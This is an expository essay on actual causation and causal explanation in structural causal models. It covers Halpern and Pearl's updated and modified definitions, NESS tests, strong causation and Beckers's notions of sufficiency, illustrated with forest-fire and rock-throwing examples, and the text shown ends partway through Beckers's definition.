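# Actual Causes and Causal Explanations: How They Differ and Why Explanations Must Be Sufficient

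## Causal models and the two questions asked of them

An actual cause is a particular event that brought about another particular event, as when a lightning strike sets fire to a forest. A causal explanation is a set of facts that lets someone see why an event happened. People use "because" for both, but an event can cause another without being enough to explain it. Suppose the wood in a forest is so wet that it takes two sources of flame to start a fire. Lightning strikes, someone drops a lit match, and the forest burns. The lightning caused the fire, because the forest would not have burned without it. But "lightning struck" does not explain the fire to someone who knows the wood was wet and has not heard about the match, since lightning alone would not have started it.

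*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) defines the two notions separately, causes in Part I and explanations in Part II. Someone who asks what caused a fire, in Halpern and Pearl's sense, already knows about the fire and all the other relevant facts, here the lightning, the match and the wet wood, and only needs to identify which of them caused it. Someone who asks for an explanation lacks some of the facts, and a good answer supplies them. When a fire needs two flames, naming one of them would, in their words, "only beg another 'How come?' question".

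So a fact can explain an event to one person and not to another, even though the event's cause is the same for both. In Part II of *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which a Mr. Johansson has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows that asbestos fibres cause lung cancer, but not where Johansson worked, gets an explanation from hearing about his job. Someone who knows about his job, but not the danger, needs to hear that asbestos fibres cause lung cancer.

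### Variables, equations and contexts

Both definitions use Pearl's version of structural causal models. Such a model is a set of variables with one equation for each modelled variable, which determines its value from the values of the others. The technique goes back to Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s and is standard in the social sciences.

Halpern (2025), in *Explanations of Mathematical Statements*, writes the forest fire with three variables that each take the value 1 or 0. L is 1 if lightning strikes, MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and FF is 1 if there is a forest fire. These are endogenous variables, which means that equations inside the model set their values. The humidity and temperature that bring on lightning, and whatever goes on in the arsonist's mind, stay outside. One exogenous variable, U, stands in for all of that, and the model has no equation for it. U takes values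 of the form (i, j), where i settles whether lightning strikes and j whether the match falls:

L = i  
MD = j

The last equation depends on the forest. In the disjunctive fire model either flame is enough, and in the conjunctive fire model (the wet wood) the fire needs both:

Disjunctive: FF = max(L, MD)  
Conjunctive: FF = min(L, MD)

The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language. The values on the right set the value on the left, but the value on the left does not set the values on the right. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) points out that if the forest catches fire in some other way, that does not force L or MD to be 1.

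A context is a setting of the exogenous variables. The models here contain no feedback loops, so a context fixes the value of every other variable. U determines L and MD, which then determine FF. Each of the four contexts is named by the values that L and MD take in it. There is neither lightning nor a match in (0,0), only lightning in (1,0), only a match in (0,1), and both in (1,1). The expression (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in model M in context u.

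### Interventions

An intervention sets a variable's value from outside, overriding its equation. *Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock 2021) shows this by striking out the old equation and writing the new value beside it. The formula [X←x]φ means that φ would hold if X were set to x.

In the conjunctive model with context (1,1), an intervention that prevents the lightning replaces the equation L = i with L = 0. The match still falls, so MD = 1 and FF = min(0, 1) = 0, which makes [L←0](FF = 0) true. In the disjunctive model, the match alone can burn the forest, so the same intervention gives FF = max(0, 1) = 1 and [L←0](FF = 1) is true. The table gives the result for all four contexts.

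| Context (L, MD) | Disjunctive: FF | Disjunctive: FF after L←0 | Conjunctive: FF | Conjunctive: FF after L←0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An intervention changes only what is downstream of it. If a fire crew keeps the forest from burning, FF becomes 0 while L and MD keep their values, so [FF←0](L = 1) is true in context (1,1). The same asymmetry separates causes from symptoms. Low air pressure causes a low barometer reading and not the reverse, since pushing the needle up doesn't change the air pressure.

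Halpern and Pearl tell the fire story with two arsonists instead of lightning and a match. Their variables ML₁ and ML₂ record whether each arsonist drops a match, and FB records whether the forest burns down. The equations have the same form, with ML₁ in place of L, ML₂ in place of MD and FB in place of FF. Their contexts u₀₀ to u₁₁ correspond to (0, 0) to (1, 1). They make the two calculations above when they observe that, without the first arsonist's match, the forest still burns in the disjunctive scenario but not in the conjunctive one.

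### Particular events, general claims and the choice of model

Halpern and Hitchcock argue that defining actual causation with a causal model is not circular, even though the model already contains causal information. Their reason is that the equations describe what would happen under every possible intervention, regardless of what did happen. The equation FF = max(L, MD) does not determine whether lightning or an arsonist caused the fire, or even whether there was a fire. It supports the general claim that lightning can start forest fires. "Lightning caused this fire" is a claim about particular events, so judging it also requires the context. In context (0,1) of the disjunctive model, the general claim still holds and the forest burns, but lightning did not cause the fire because there was no lightning.

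The epidemiologist VanderWeele (2009) reads the word "actual" in "actual cause" as marking this contrast, between "X caused Y" in one case and "X is a cause of Y" in general. Halpern and Pearl also distinguish the two questions by time. Whether X could bring about changes in Y is a forward-looking question, while whether arson caused the fire of June 10, 2000 is a question about a past scenario whose facts are known. Hitchcock adds that a model can describe a single episode and support predictions about interventions in it before anyone has defined "actual cause". Actual causation is therefore more specialised than causation among particular events, and requires a definition in addition to the model's equations.

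Every verdict in that layer is relative to a model. Only endogenous variables can be causes, so oxygen can count as a cause of a fire only if the modeller includes it as an endogenous variable, as someone studying fires on Mount Everest might, rather than leaving it in the background.

A railway example, which Halpern and Pearl take from the philosopher Ned Hall, shows that whether an event counts as a cause can depend on the choice of variables. An engineer flips a switch, so that an approaching train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives either way. Let F = 1 stand for the flip and A = 1 for the arrival. If the model has a single variable for the track taken, the train arrives whatever value that variable has, so the flip is not a cause of the arrival. Suppose instead that each track has its own variable, with RT = F for the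 right, LT = 1 − F for the left, and A = max(RT, LT). If LT is held at its actual value of 0 and F is set to 0, the train is on neither track, so A = 0 and the flip is a cause of the arrival. Halpern and Pearl accept both verdicts. They argue that the model with separate variables describes a different story, in which one track can fail while the other works.

Halpern and Pearl consider it a feature that causal verdicts depend on the model, even though this seems to let a modeller get any answer. They argue that it shifts the debate to which model better represents the situation, which is where it belongs and what people already argue about in court. According to Halpern and Hitchcock, the choice of variables is partly subjective, but once the variables are chosen, the world determines the equations, and in principle anyone can check them by intervening. The choice of variables also has limits.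 Two variables should not stand for logically connected events. If one variable stands for "Martha says hello" and another for "Martha says hello loudly", the model allows an intervention in which she says it loudly without saying it, which makes no sense. An opponent also has good reason to reject a verdict that keeps changing as the modeller adds detail.

Halpern and Hitchcock admit that such considerations will not usually single out one model, and Hitchcock still lists what makes a model the "right" one among the open problems. The reply to the objection that modellers have too much freedom is therefore strong for the equations but weaker for the variables. A claim that C caused E is incomplete until the audience knows, or can guess, which variables the speaker has in mind.

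### Two meanings of "contingency"

A claim that something "holds under all contingencies" can mean two quite different things.

A structural contingency is a setting of other variables, W, that one holds fixed while testing whether an effect depends on a candidate cause. Halpern and Pearl define it as a change to the model in which some mechanisms break down while the context stays the same. Holding LT at 0 in the railway example was a structural contingency. In the disjunctive fire example in context (1,1), stopping the lightning doesn't prevent the fire, because the match still starts it. If MD is held at 0, stopping the lightning does prevent the fire. Under Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition, one suitable structural contingency is enough for the lightning to be an actual cause.

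The word can also mean a whole context that someone considers possible. A person who doesn't know whether lightning struck or whether a match fell considers four contexts possible, and describing them requires no intervention. A person's epistemic state, K, is the set of contexts they consider possible.

Structural contingencies and contexts are easy to confuse in the fire models because they can produce identical values. Setting MD to 0 in context (1,1) gives lightning and no match, as does context (1,0) without intervention. The difference is clear in the two-variable railway model, where holding LT at 0 while setting F to 0 is a structural contingency, but no context produces this combination because LT = 1 − F.

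Halpern and Pearl's explanations quantify over the contexts in K, which leaves out those the person has already ruled out, and not over structural contingencies. In one of Halpern's examples, this changes what counts as an explanation. Someone knows that the wood is wet and that lightning struck, but not whether anyone dropped a match, so K contains (1,0) and (1,1). In both contexts [MD←1](FF = 1) is true, so for this person a dropped match guarantees the fire. It does not guarantee the fire under every structural contingency, because [L←0, MD←1](FF = 0) is true, meaning that the match starts no fire without the lightning. Halpern counts the match alone as an explanation here, but it would not be one if explanations had to guarantee the fire under every setting of the other variables.

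Halpern calls that explanation trivial, since anyone who knows the equation and sees the fire can infer the match. The same kind of inference works in the wet forest example. Someone who knows that the fire needed both flames, and that these were the only two possible, can infer the lightning and the match from the burned forest. In the 2005 definition, K contains only contexts in which the explanandum, the fact to be explained, is true. For the conjunctive fire, that leaves only (1,1), and Halpern and Pearl say that no explanation is necessary. They add other possible causes, such as unattended campfires, so that one can no longer infer the lightning and the match from the fire alone. The revised definition in Halpern's 2016 book allows K to include contexts without a fire. If K contains all four contexts, only the lightning and the match together explain the conjunctive fire.

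*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) gives an example in which K contains only contexts that produce the explanandum, E. The listener, Bob, knows that E happened, and that E happens if A and B both happen or if C happens. Five of the eight combinations of A, B and C produce E, and Bob's epistemic state consists of those five.

Bob is sure of the equations. For people who are not, such as the person who had never heard that asbestos is dangerous, K has to contain pairs of a model and a context. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, note that one can still use contexts alone without losing generality, because an extra exogenous variable can record which model is true.

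## Actual causation: one suitable contingency is enough

Courts often decide whether one event caused another by asking whether the second would have happened but for the first. In a causal model, X = x is a but-for cause of φ if both are true in the context and setting X to some other value x′ would make φ false. The last condition is written [X←x′]¬φ, where ¬ means "not". In the wet forest, [L←0](FF = 0) is true, so the lightning is a but-for cause of the fire.

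The but-for test gives the wrong answer when a backup would have produced the same effect, a problem that Hitchcock traces to a 1925 law review article. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives a moment earlier and shatters the bottle, so Billy's hits nothing. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle. Her throw therefore fails the but-for test, even though it plainly caused the bottle to shatter.

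Philosophers call this preemption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), nearly everyone judges the preempting event to be a cause. Beckers and Vennekens, who have a rival definition, do not. The entry concludes that causes need not be necessary for their effects. Sufficiency doesn't distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's either, since each was enough to shatter the bottle. Suzy's throw differs in the process that connects it to the shattering.

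### A model of the two throws

Let ST = 1 if Suzy throws, BT = 1 if Billy throws and BS = 1 if the bottle shatters. A model with only these variables has the equation BS = max(ST, BT), which is the disjunctive fire model with the variables renamed. ST and BT are interchangeable in this model, so no definition that uses the model alone could count Suzy's throw as a cause and not Billy's.

Halpern and Pearl therefore add two variables. SH is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and BH is 1 if Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact:

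SH = ST  
BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)  
BS = max(SH, BH)

The context settles who throws, and here both do. The table works out what happens in that context under several interventions.

| Intervention | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ST←0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| BT←0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ST←0, BT←0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ST←0, BH←0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

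The second and third rows show that both throws fail the but-for test. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed looking instead for a chain of events from cause to effect, each a but-for cause of the next. Suzy's throw fails this test too. It is a but-for cause of her rock's hitting the bottle, but that hit is not a but-for cause of the bottle's shattering, because if her rock had not hit, Billy's would have, so [SH←0](BS = 1) is true.

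Halpern and Pearl take seriously the objection that SH and BH build the answer into the model. They say that it "borders on cheating" to give BS separate values for "shattered by Suzy's rock" and "shattered by Billy's rock", since the modeller would have to identify the cause before writing down the model. They defend SH and BH by comparing them to evidence in court. To show that one gunman's shot killed the victim and another's did not, a prosecutor points to something that would have been different if the other shot had been the fatal one, such as the side on which the bullet entered. A model of preemption likewise needs a variable whose value depends on which candidate was the cause.

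They also give a version that doesn't specify whose rock hits. At each moment, a rock hits if someone throws it then and the bottle is not yet broken, and the bottle is broken if it was broken a moment earlier or a rock hits it now. The same two equations apply to both children, and the 2005 definition still counts only Suzy's throw as a cause. This answers most of the objection, although the modeller still has to know who threw first.

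### The updated definition

Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition, which later work calls the updated definition, keeps the but-for test but lets one apply it under a structural contingency. X = x, where X may be one variable or several, is an actual cause of φ in model M and context u if three conditions hold.

AC1. (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The candidate cause and the effect both happened.

AC2. There is a way to divide the endogenous variables into two sets, Z and W, with X in Z, and there are values x′ for X and w for W, such that:

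- (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X←x′, W←w]¬φ;
- (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X←x, W′←w, Z′←z\*]φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, where z\* stands for the actual values of the variables in Z.

AC3. X is minimal, which means that no smaller part of X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 removes padding. Without it, if dropping a match causes a fire, then so does dropping a match and sneezing.

The difficult part of the definition is AC2, and its logical form matters more than its details. AC2 is an existential condition, so to satisfy it, someone who claims that X = x caused φ needs only one division of the variables and one setting under which φ depends on X. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls the successful combination of W, w and x′ a witness. The search for a witness covers structural contingencies in the one actual context and doesn't involve anyone's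 epistemic state.

For Suzy's throw, we can put BT in W and set it to 0. AC2(a) then holds by the fourth row of the table, because the bottle survives if neither Suzy nor Billy throws. AC2(b) also holds, because whenever ST = 1, SH is also 1, and the bottle shatters whether BT is 0 or 1 and whichever other variables we reset to their actual values. So ST = 1 is an actual cause of BS = 1.

Billy's throw also satisfies AC2(a), but it fails AC2(b). With ST in W and set to 0, the shattering depends on Billy's throw, so AC2(a) holds. AC2(a) alone would make both throws causes, and AC2(b) exists to limit this permissiveness. It requires that, with X at its actual value, the effect still occurs under the contingency, even if only part of the contingency is applied and other variables are returned to their actual values. Billy's rock did not actually hit, so BH returns to 0. In the last row of the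 table, Billy throws, no rock hits, and the bottle stays whole, which violates AC2(b).

Showing that Billy's throw is not a cause means ruling out every other witness as well, which Halpern leaves to the reader. A short argument covers them all. The shattering can depend on Billy's throw only if Suzy's rock misses, so any witness must bring SH to 0, either directly or through ST. Suppose Billy then throws. If BH is in Z, AC2(b) allows one to restore it to 0. If BH is in W, its value there must already be 0, since otherwise the bottle would have shattered without his throw and AC2(a) would have failed. Either way neither rock hits, and the effect disappears. (Putting BS itself in W is no help, because AC2(a) would need it at 0 and AC2(b) would then fail at once.)

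In 2005, Halpern and Pearl added the requirement that the effect survive every *part* of the contingency. Their original 2001 definition tested only the contingency as a whole, and Hopkins and Pearl found a case where that gave the wrong result. A prisoner can die in two ways. Either B fires a gun that A has loaded for him, or C fires a gun that C has loaded himself. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, C does, and the prisoner dies. Under the contingency in which B shoots and C doesn't, the death depends on A's loading, so the 2001 definition counts A's loading as a cause even though B's gun never fired. The 2005 definition also tests the part of the contingency in which C is stopped but B still doesn't shoot. The prisoner then lives even though A loaded the gun, so A's loading is not a cause. Hitchcock thinks the 2001 definition gives the right result if the model has one more variable, much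 as the rock-throwing example needed SH and BH.

### The modified definition

Halpern's 2015 revision does away with AC2(b) by allowing less in AC2(a). One may hold other variables fixed, but only at the values they actually have. AC1 and AC3 stay as they were, and AC2 becomes:

AC2 (modified). There is a set W of endogenous variables, with actual values w\*, and there is a value x′ for X such that (M, u) ⊨ [X←x′, W←w\*]¬φ.

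AC2(b) is now redundant. Setting both X and W to their actual values changes nothing, so the effect still occurs.

Suzy's throw is a cause because the bottle survives if we hold BH at its actual value, 0, and set ST to 0. No such contingency exists for Billy's throw. The model has four other variables, so there are sixteen sets of them that we could hold fixed, but in every case Suzy's rock hits and the bottle shatters whether or not Billy throws. The last row of the table disqualifies Billy's throw as a cause under the updated definition and is the witness for Suzy's throw under the modified one.

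AC3 also helps rule out Billy's throw as part of a cause. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, apply the but-for test to sets of events in this model. No single throw or hit passes, but four pairs do. One of these must be the pair of throws, since the bottle survives if neither Suzy nor Billy throws. A but-for test that accepted pairs would make Billy's throw part of a joint cause. The modified definition doesn't, because Suzy's throw qualifies as a cause by itself when BH is held at 0, and AC3 excludes any larger set that contains it.

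Halpern gives actual values this privilege because people argue this way. When asked why Suzy and not Billy was the cause, they point out that her rock hit and his didn't. Halpern and Pass call Suzy's throw a but-for cause *conditional on* Billy's rock not hitting. They concede that holding this fact fixed looks ad hoc, and defend it with a loan example. An applicant's gender might affect the lender's decision in two ways, through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the applicant is. To isolate the influence through salary, one holds perceived reliability at its actual value and varies gender. Holding BH fixed isolates the path through Suzy's rock in the same way.

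The witness is still an odd state of affairs. Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, nothing is in his way, and his rock doesn't hit. Rosenberg and Glymour, in *Actual Causality*, their review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same title, complain that this contradicts the assumption about Billy's aim that makes the example interesting. They direct the complaint at Halpern's further proposal that witnesses should be at least as normal as the actual world, and it is strong there. It is weaker against the plain modified definition, which has no such requirement. The equations give BH = 1 whenever Billy throws and Suzy doesn't, so no context of this model produces the witness, which is purely a structural contingency.

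### The two definitions and the two fires

In the fire models the definitions part company. Take context (1,1).

In the conjunctive model, each flame is a but-for cause. Halpern proves that a single but-for cause is a cause under every version of the definition, with W empty, so all versions count each flame as a cause here.

In the disjunctive model, neither the lightning nor the match is a but-for cause. The updated definition allows the contingency MD = 0, under which the fire depends on the lightning. When L = 1, the fire occurs whether MD is 0 or 1, so AC2(b) holds and the lightning is a cause. The match is a cause by the same reasoning. The modified definition rules out that contingency because the match was actually dropped. Holding MD at 1 guarantees the fire, so the lightning alone is not a cause. Setting both L and MD to 0 prevents the fire, but changing only one of them does not,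 so the cause is the conjunction L = 1 ∧ MD = 1.

| Candidate in context (1,1) | Disjunctive, updated | Disjunctive, modified | Conjunctive, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | Cause | Part of a cause | Cause |
| MD = 1 | Cause | Part of a cause | Cause |
| L = 1 ∧ MD = 1 | Not a cause (AC3) | Cause | Not a cause (AC3) |

The modified definition's verdicts are easy to get backwards. If one flame is enough to burn the forest, the cause is the conjunction of both flames, but if two are needed, each flame is a cause by itself. A conjunctive cause lists everything that would have to change to undo the effect, not everything that had to come together to produce it.

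Halpern considers it an advantage of the modified definition that it distinguishes the two forests. But the definition departs somewhat from ordinary speech. Hitchcock reports that when two rocks hit a window at the same instant, most people judge that both throws are causes, though he allows that they may be parts of a joint cause. Halpern addresses this by calling each conjunct of a cause "part of a cause", and he observes that what people call causes in everyday language often correspond to these parts. Under that convention, one can say on either definition that the lightning caused the disjunctive fire.

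The convention does not make the two definitions equivalent. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the updated one, but the converse is false. In Brad Weslake's example, a lamp has three switches, each of which can be set to −1, 0 or 1. The lamp lights if at least two switches match. Switch A is at 1, and B and C are both at −1. The updated definition counts A's position as a cause of the light, because if B had been at 1, the light would have depended on A. Under the modified definition, A's position is not even part of a cause. B and C are each but-for causes, and AC3 rejects any larger set that includes either of them.

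Calling every part of a cause a cause makes the lightning a cause, but in other examples it brings back a verdict that the modified definition was supposed to avoid. In one, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival. The updated definition makes it a cause because of the contingency in which the coffee was poisoned. Under the modified definition, the antidote is not a cause by itself, but the antidote and the assassin's restraint together are, so the antidote is part of a cause. Halpern finds this "not so unreasonable" and adds that considerations of normality can remove it.

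The verdicts also depend on which variables the model includes. Suppose we add three variables to the disjunctive model to record whether the fire came from lightning only, from the match only or from both. In context (1,1), "lightning only" and "match only" are both 0. If we hold them at 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire, so under the modified definition the lightning is now a cause by itself, and so is the match. Halpern defends the change by arguing that a modeller who includes these variables cares how the fire came about, and that without the lightning it would have come about differently. If the modeller adds just the "match only" variable, the model has the same structure as the Suzy and Billy model, with the lightning in Suzy's place, and the match is not even part of a cause.

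Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. Woydt and colleagues adopt the modified version because it is conceptually clear and checking a single candidate takes less computation. The updated version is closer to how people talk about overdetermined fires, while the modified one handles the lamp example better. The choice makes little difference to what a listener can infer from a causal claim, because both definitions need only one witness.

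### What a true causal claim commits its speaker to

Someone who says that the lightning caused the fire is claiming that lightning struck, that the forest burned, and that the fire depended on the lightning under at least one permissible setting of the other variables. The speaker need not specify the setting, and the fire may have other causes. In the conjunctive model, the match caused the fire just as much as the lightning did.

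A listener who hears only that X caused Y also cannot tell whether removing X would have prevented Y. Removing the lightning would have prevented the fire in the wet forest, but keeping Suzy at home would not have saved the bottle, even though her throw broke it.

The claim also doesn't guarantee that the effect would follow from the cause in other circumstances. In the conjunctive model, lightning is a cause of the fire in context (1,1), yet in context (1,0) lightning strikes and nothing burns. The effect isn't guaranteed under structural contingencies either, since [L←1, MD←0](FF = 0) is true in context (1,1) itself. Neither fact counts against the causal claim, because AC2(b) requires the effect to persist only under the contingency that serves as the witness and parts of it. For the lightning, W can be empty, so the test does not cover the case of a forest without a match. Halpern and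 Pearl also describe a stricter condition, AC2(c), under which the effect would have to follow for every setting of W, but their definition of an actual cause does not include it.

One witness is enough to show that Suzy's throw was a cause, but showing that Billy's throw was not a cause requires showing that no witness exists. Both conclusions assume that the context is known. A person unsure whose rock arrived first has more than one context to consider. "Suzy threw" may then be true and name the actual cause without explaining to that person why the bottle broke.

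## Sufficiency under every setting, and why causation does not require it

In the wet forest, the match caused the fire, although it could not have started one without the lightning. Many philosophers and lawyers think causation still involves sufficiency, because a cause belongs to a group of conditions that together were sufficient for the effect and would not have been sufficient without that cause.

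J. L. Mackie put this forward in 1965 as the INUS condition, under which a cause is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The legal version, which H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré introduced and Richard Wright developed, is the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". As Halpern (2008) states the test in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, A is a cause of B if there is a set S of events that all occurred, such that S is sufficient for B and S without A is not.

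The test gives the right result for both fires. In the conjunctive model, the lightning and the match together form a sufficient set, and neither is sufficient alone. In the disjunctive model, the lightning forms a sufficient set by itself, and removing it leaves only the empty set, which is not sufficient. The lightning is therefore a cause even though the match would have burned the forest anyway.

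### What "sufficient" might mean

Wright gives an example of preemption in which Paula poisons Victoria's tea and Victoria drinks it, but Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison can work. The poisoning and the drinking together look sufficient for death, and the drinking alone does not, so the NESS test seems to wrongly count Paula's poisoning as a cause. Wright replies that the sufficient set must also include Victoria's being alive when the poison took effect, but she was already dead by then. Halpern objects that this addition makes the set no more sufficient, because if Victoria drinks the poisoned tea, either she is alive when the poison takes effect and dies of it, or she is already dead. If the set must include her being alive, it is hard to see why it should not also include her not being immune and nobody's giving her an antidote.

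Wright means something narrower by causal sufficiency than a guarantee. In a passage that Sander Beckers quotes in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), Wright says that a set is causally sufficient when it fulfils every condition in the "if" part of a causal law whose "then" part is the effect. A law about poison, for example, would presumably include the condition that the victim is alive. Beckers takes such laws from the equations, so E = max(A, B) contains two of them, "if A = 1 then E = 1" and "if B = 1 then E = 1". Philosophers also disagree about whether preemption defeats the older accounts. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, argues that Mackie's account handles preemption better than any other, though it has different problems.

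Halpern instead repairs the definition using interventions. He calls S sufficient for φ if [S]φ is true in every context of the model, where [S] sets each variable in S to the value S specifies. Paula's poisoning meets this condition, so he also requires S to remain sufficient when any other facts from the actual context are held fixed. Suppose a variable records whether Victoria lives until the poison acts and then dies. Fixing it at its actual value, 0, prevents the poison from causing her death, so she survives in contexts where Sharon doesn't shoot. In the rock-throwing model, fixing BH at 0 similarly prevents Billy's throw from shattering the bottle.

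Halpern points out that if a cause must be sufficient in every context, some events have no cause. Suppose the weather is exogenous and bad weather would cancel an election. The day is fine, A votes for Mr B, and Mr B wins. In some contexts the election is cancelled, so no set of votes guarantees his victory in every context. By this test, nothing caused Mr B to win. Halpern concludes that the requirement is arguably too strong, and instead requires sufficiency only in a chosen set of contexts.

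### Sustenance, causal beams and strong causes

In his 2000 book on causality, Pearl also started from the NESS idea and claimed that causal models could make it precise where ordinary logic could not. His condition keeps the actual context fixed and varies the settings of other variables instead. X = x *sustains* φ against a set of variables W if [X←x, W←w″]φ is true for every setting w″ of W. He used this condition to build the *causal beam*, a set of variables between cause and effect that keep their actual values however one sets the variables outside it.

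Halpern and Pearl show that the beam definition is too strict. Suppose two people vote for a measure that needs only one vote. A machine counts the votes, and the result depends on the count, which is 2. If the second vote changes, the first vote alone can't keep the count at 2, so the beam must include the second vote. But with the second vote in place, the measure passes with or without the first. Under the beam definition, the measure's passing therefore has no cause. Under the updated definition, the count may drop to 1 because only the effect has to stay the same, and each vote is a cause.

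Halpern and Pearl kept sustenance as an optional extra clause:

AC2(c). (M, u) ⊨ [X←x, W←w″]φ for all settings w″ of W.

A *strong cause* satisfies AC2(c) as well as the conditions for an actual cause. AC2(b) tests only the witness and its parts, while AC2(c) tests every value that the variables in W can take.

The clause is weaker than it looks, because whoever makes the causal claim chooses W. In the version of the fires with two arsonists, both drop matches. In the disjunctive model, W contains the second match, ML₂, and the witness sets it to 0. The first match burns the forest whether ML₂ is 0 or 1, so it is a strong cause. In the conjunctive model, that choice of W fails because there is no fire when ML₂ = 0. But the first match is a but-for cause there, so W can be empty, and AC2(c) then requires only that the forest burns in the actual context with the first match set to the value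 it already has. The first match is therefore a strong cause of the fire even though it could not have started it alone.

### The arsonist who could have called the fire brigade

Halpern and Pearl object to strong causation using a slightly modified disjunctive model. Each arsonist can now feel guilty and call the fire brigade (MLᵢ = 2), which saves the forest whatever the other one does. The table gives the value of FB, which is 1 if the forest burns down.

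| | ML₂ = 0 (no match) | ML₂ = 1 (match) | ML₂ = 2 (call) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML₁ = 0 (no match) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ML₁ = 1 (match) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ML₁ = 2 (call) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both arsonists drop matches, nobody calls, and the forest burns. To show that the first match was a cause, we compare it with no match. As in the original disjunctive model, W must contain ML₂, with 0 as its witness value. This witness satisfies the updated definition but not AC2(c), which also requires the forest to burn when ML₂ = 2. With that setting, the first match does not start a fire. The second match fails AC2(c) for the same reason. Only the two matches together are a strong cause, because removing both prevents the fire with W empty.

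Halpern and Pearl rightly find this strange. One match is still enough to burn the forest, yet a call that nobody made has turned two separate causes into one joint cause. They conclude that strong causation is too strong in cases where it differs from causation.

The conclusion that neither match is a strong cause holds only if the question is whether the first arsonist drops a match or does nothing. But AC2(a) allows any alternative value, so one may also compare his dropping a match with his calling the fire brigade, which would have saved the forest despite the other match. W can then be empty, and each match is a strong cause. The conclusion also depends on making the call a value of the arsonists' own variables. If a separate variable records whether anyone calls, one can leave it out of W, and each match is again a strong cause. This narrows the objection but hardly rescues AC2(c),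 because its result depends on how the modeller happened to encode a possibility that never came about.

In the other example, a major and a sergeant both shout "Charge!" at a corporal, who obeys the major if the major gives any order and otherwise obeys the sergeant. Under the updated definition, both orders cause the charge. The sergeant's order matters only if the major is silent, so the major's order must be in W. AC2(c) then requires the sergeant's order to produce a charge even if the major orders a retreat. The corporal would retreat in that case, so the sergeant's order is not a strong cause.

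Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, thinks these two examples give little reason to reject strong causation. Most people who have written about the corporal deny that the sergeant caused the charge, and the sergeant is not a cause under Halpern's modified definition either. In the fire example, each match is part of a strong cause, and Halpern himself later proposed treating parts of causes as causes. This is a fair reply about the verdicts, but a part of a strong cause need not guarantee anything, so calling the single match a cause gives up the guarantee that AC2(c) was meant to add.

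The wet forest is a simpler counterexample to requiring that a cause be sufficient for its effect. If a cause had to guarantee its effect under every setting of all the other variables, neither flame would be a cause of the fire, even though the forest would not have burned if either had been missing. If causation involves sufficiency, it must be the sufficiency of a set that includes the cause.

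### Beckers's notions of sufficiency

Beckers goes back to that idea and asks what the set should be sufficient for, and against which changes. His three main notions all hold across every context u. X = x is

- *directly sufficient* for Y = y if (M, u) ⊨ [X←x, C←c](Y = y) for every u and every setting c of C, where C contains all the other endogenous variables;
- *strongly sufficient* for Y = y if it is directly sufficient for some N = n, where N is a set of variables that includes Y and n gives Y the value y;
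- *weakly sufficient* for Y = y if (M, u) ⊨ [X←x](Y = y) for every u.

Direct sufficiency implies strong sufficiency, which implies weak sufficiency. Each also has an "actual" version that considers only the actual context, for six notions in total. Halpern's repair of the NESS test is also called "strong sufficiency", but it is a different condition. Sustenance, and so AC2(c), falls between weak and strong sufficiency because it allows interference with the variables in W but doesn't require the cause to fix the steps between it and the effect.

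The rock-throwing model separates the three. Here is how three events stand to the shattering of the bottle, BS = 1.

| Event | Directly sufficient | Strongly sufficient | Weakly sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SH = 1 (Suzy's rock hits) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ST = 1 (Suzy throws) | No | Yes | Yes |
| BT = 1 (Billy throws) | No | No | Yes |

If Suzy's rock hits, the bottle shatters whatever values we give the other variables. Her throw is not directly sufficient for the shattering, because the bottle would stay intact if we set SH and BH to 0. But her throw is directly sufficient for SH = 1 and BS = 1 together, since SH now belongs to N and we can no longer intervene on it. Billy's throw guarantees a broken bottle in every context, because his rock breaks it if Suzy's doesn't, but it doesn't guarantee how the bottle breaks, since whether his rock hits depends on what Suzy does. Paula's poison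 is sufficient for Victoria's death in the same weak sense.

Beckers's definition of cause keeps AC1 and AC3 and replaces AC2. X = x causes Y = y if there are a set W, held at its actual values w\*, and a network N of variables leading to Y, such that

- X = x together with W = w\* is strongly sufficient for Y = y along N; and
- for some other value x′, X = x′ together with W = w\* is not strongly sufficient for Y = y along any part of N.

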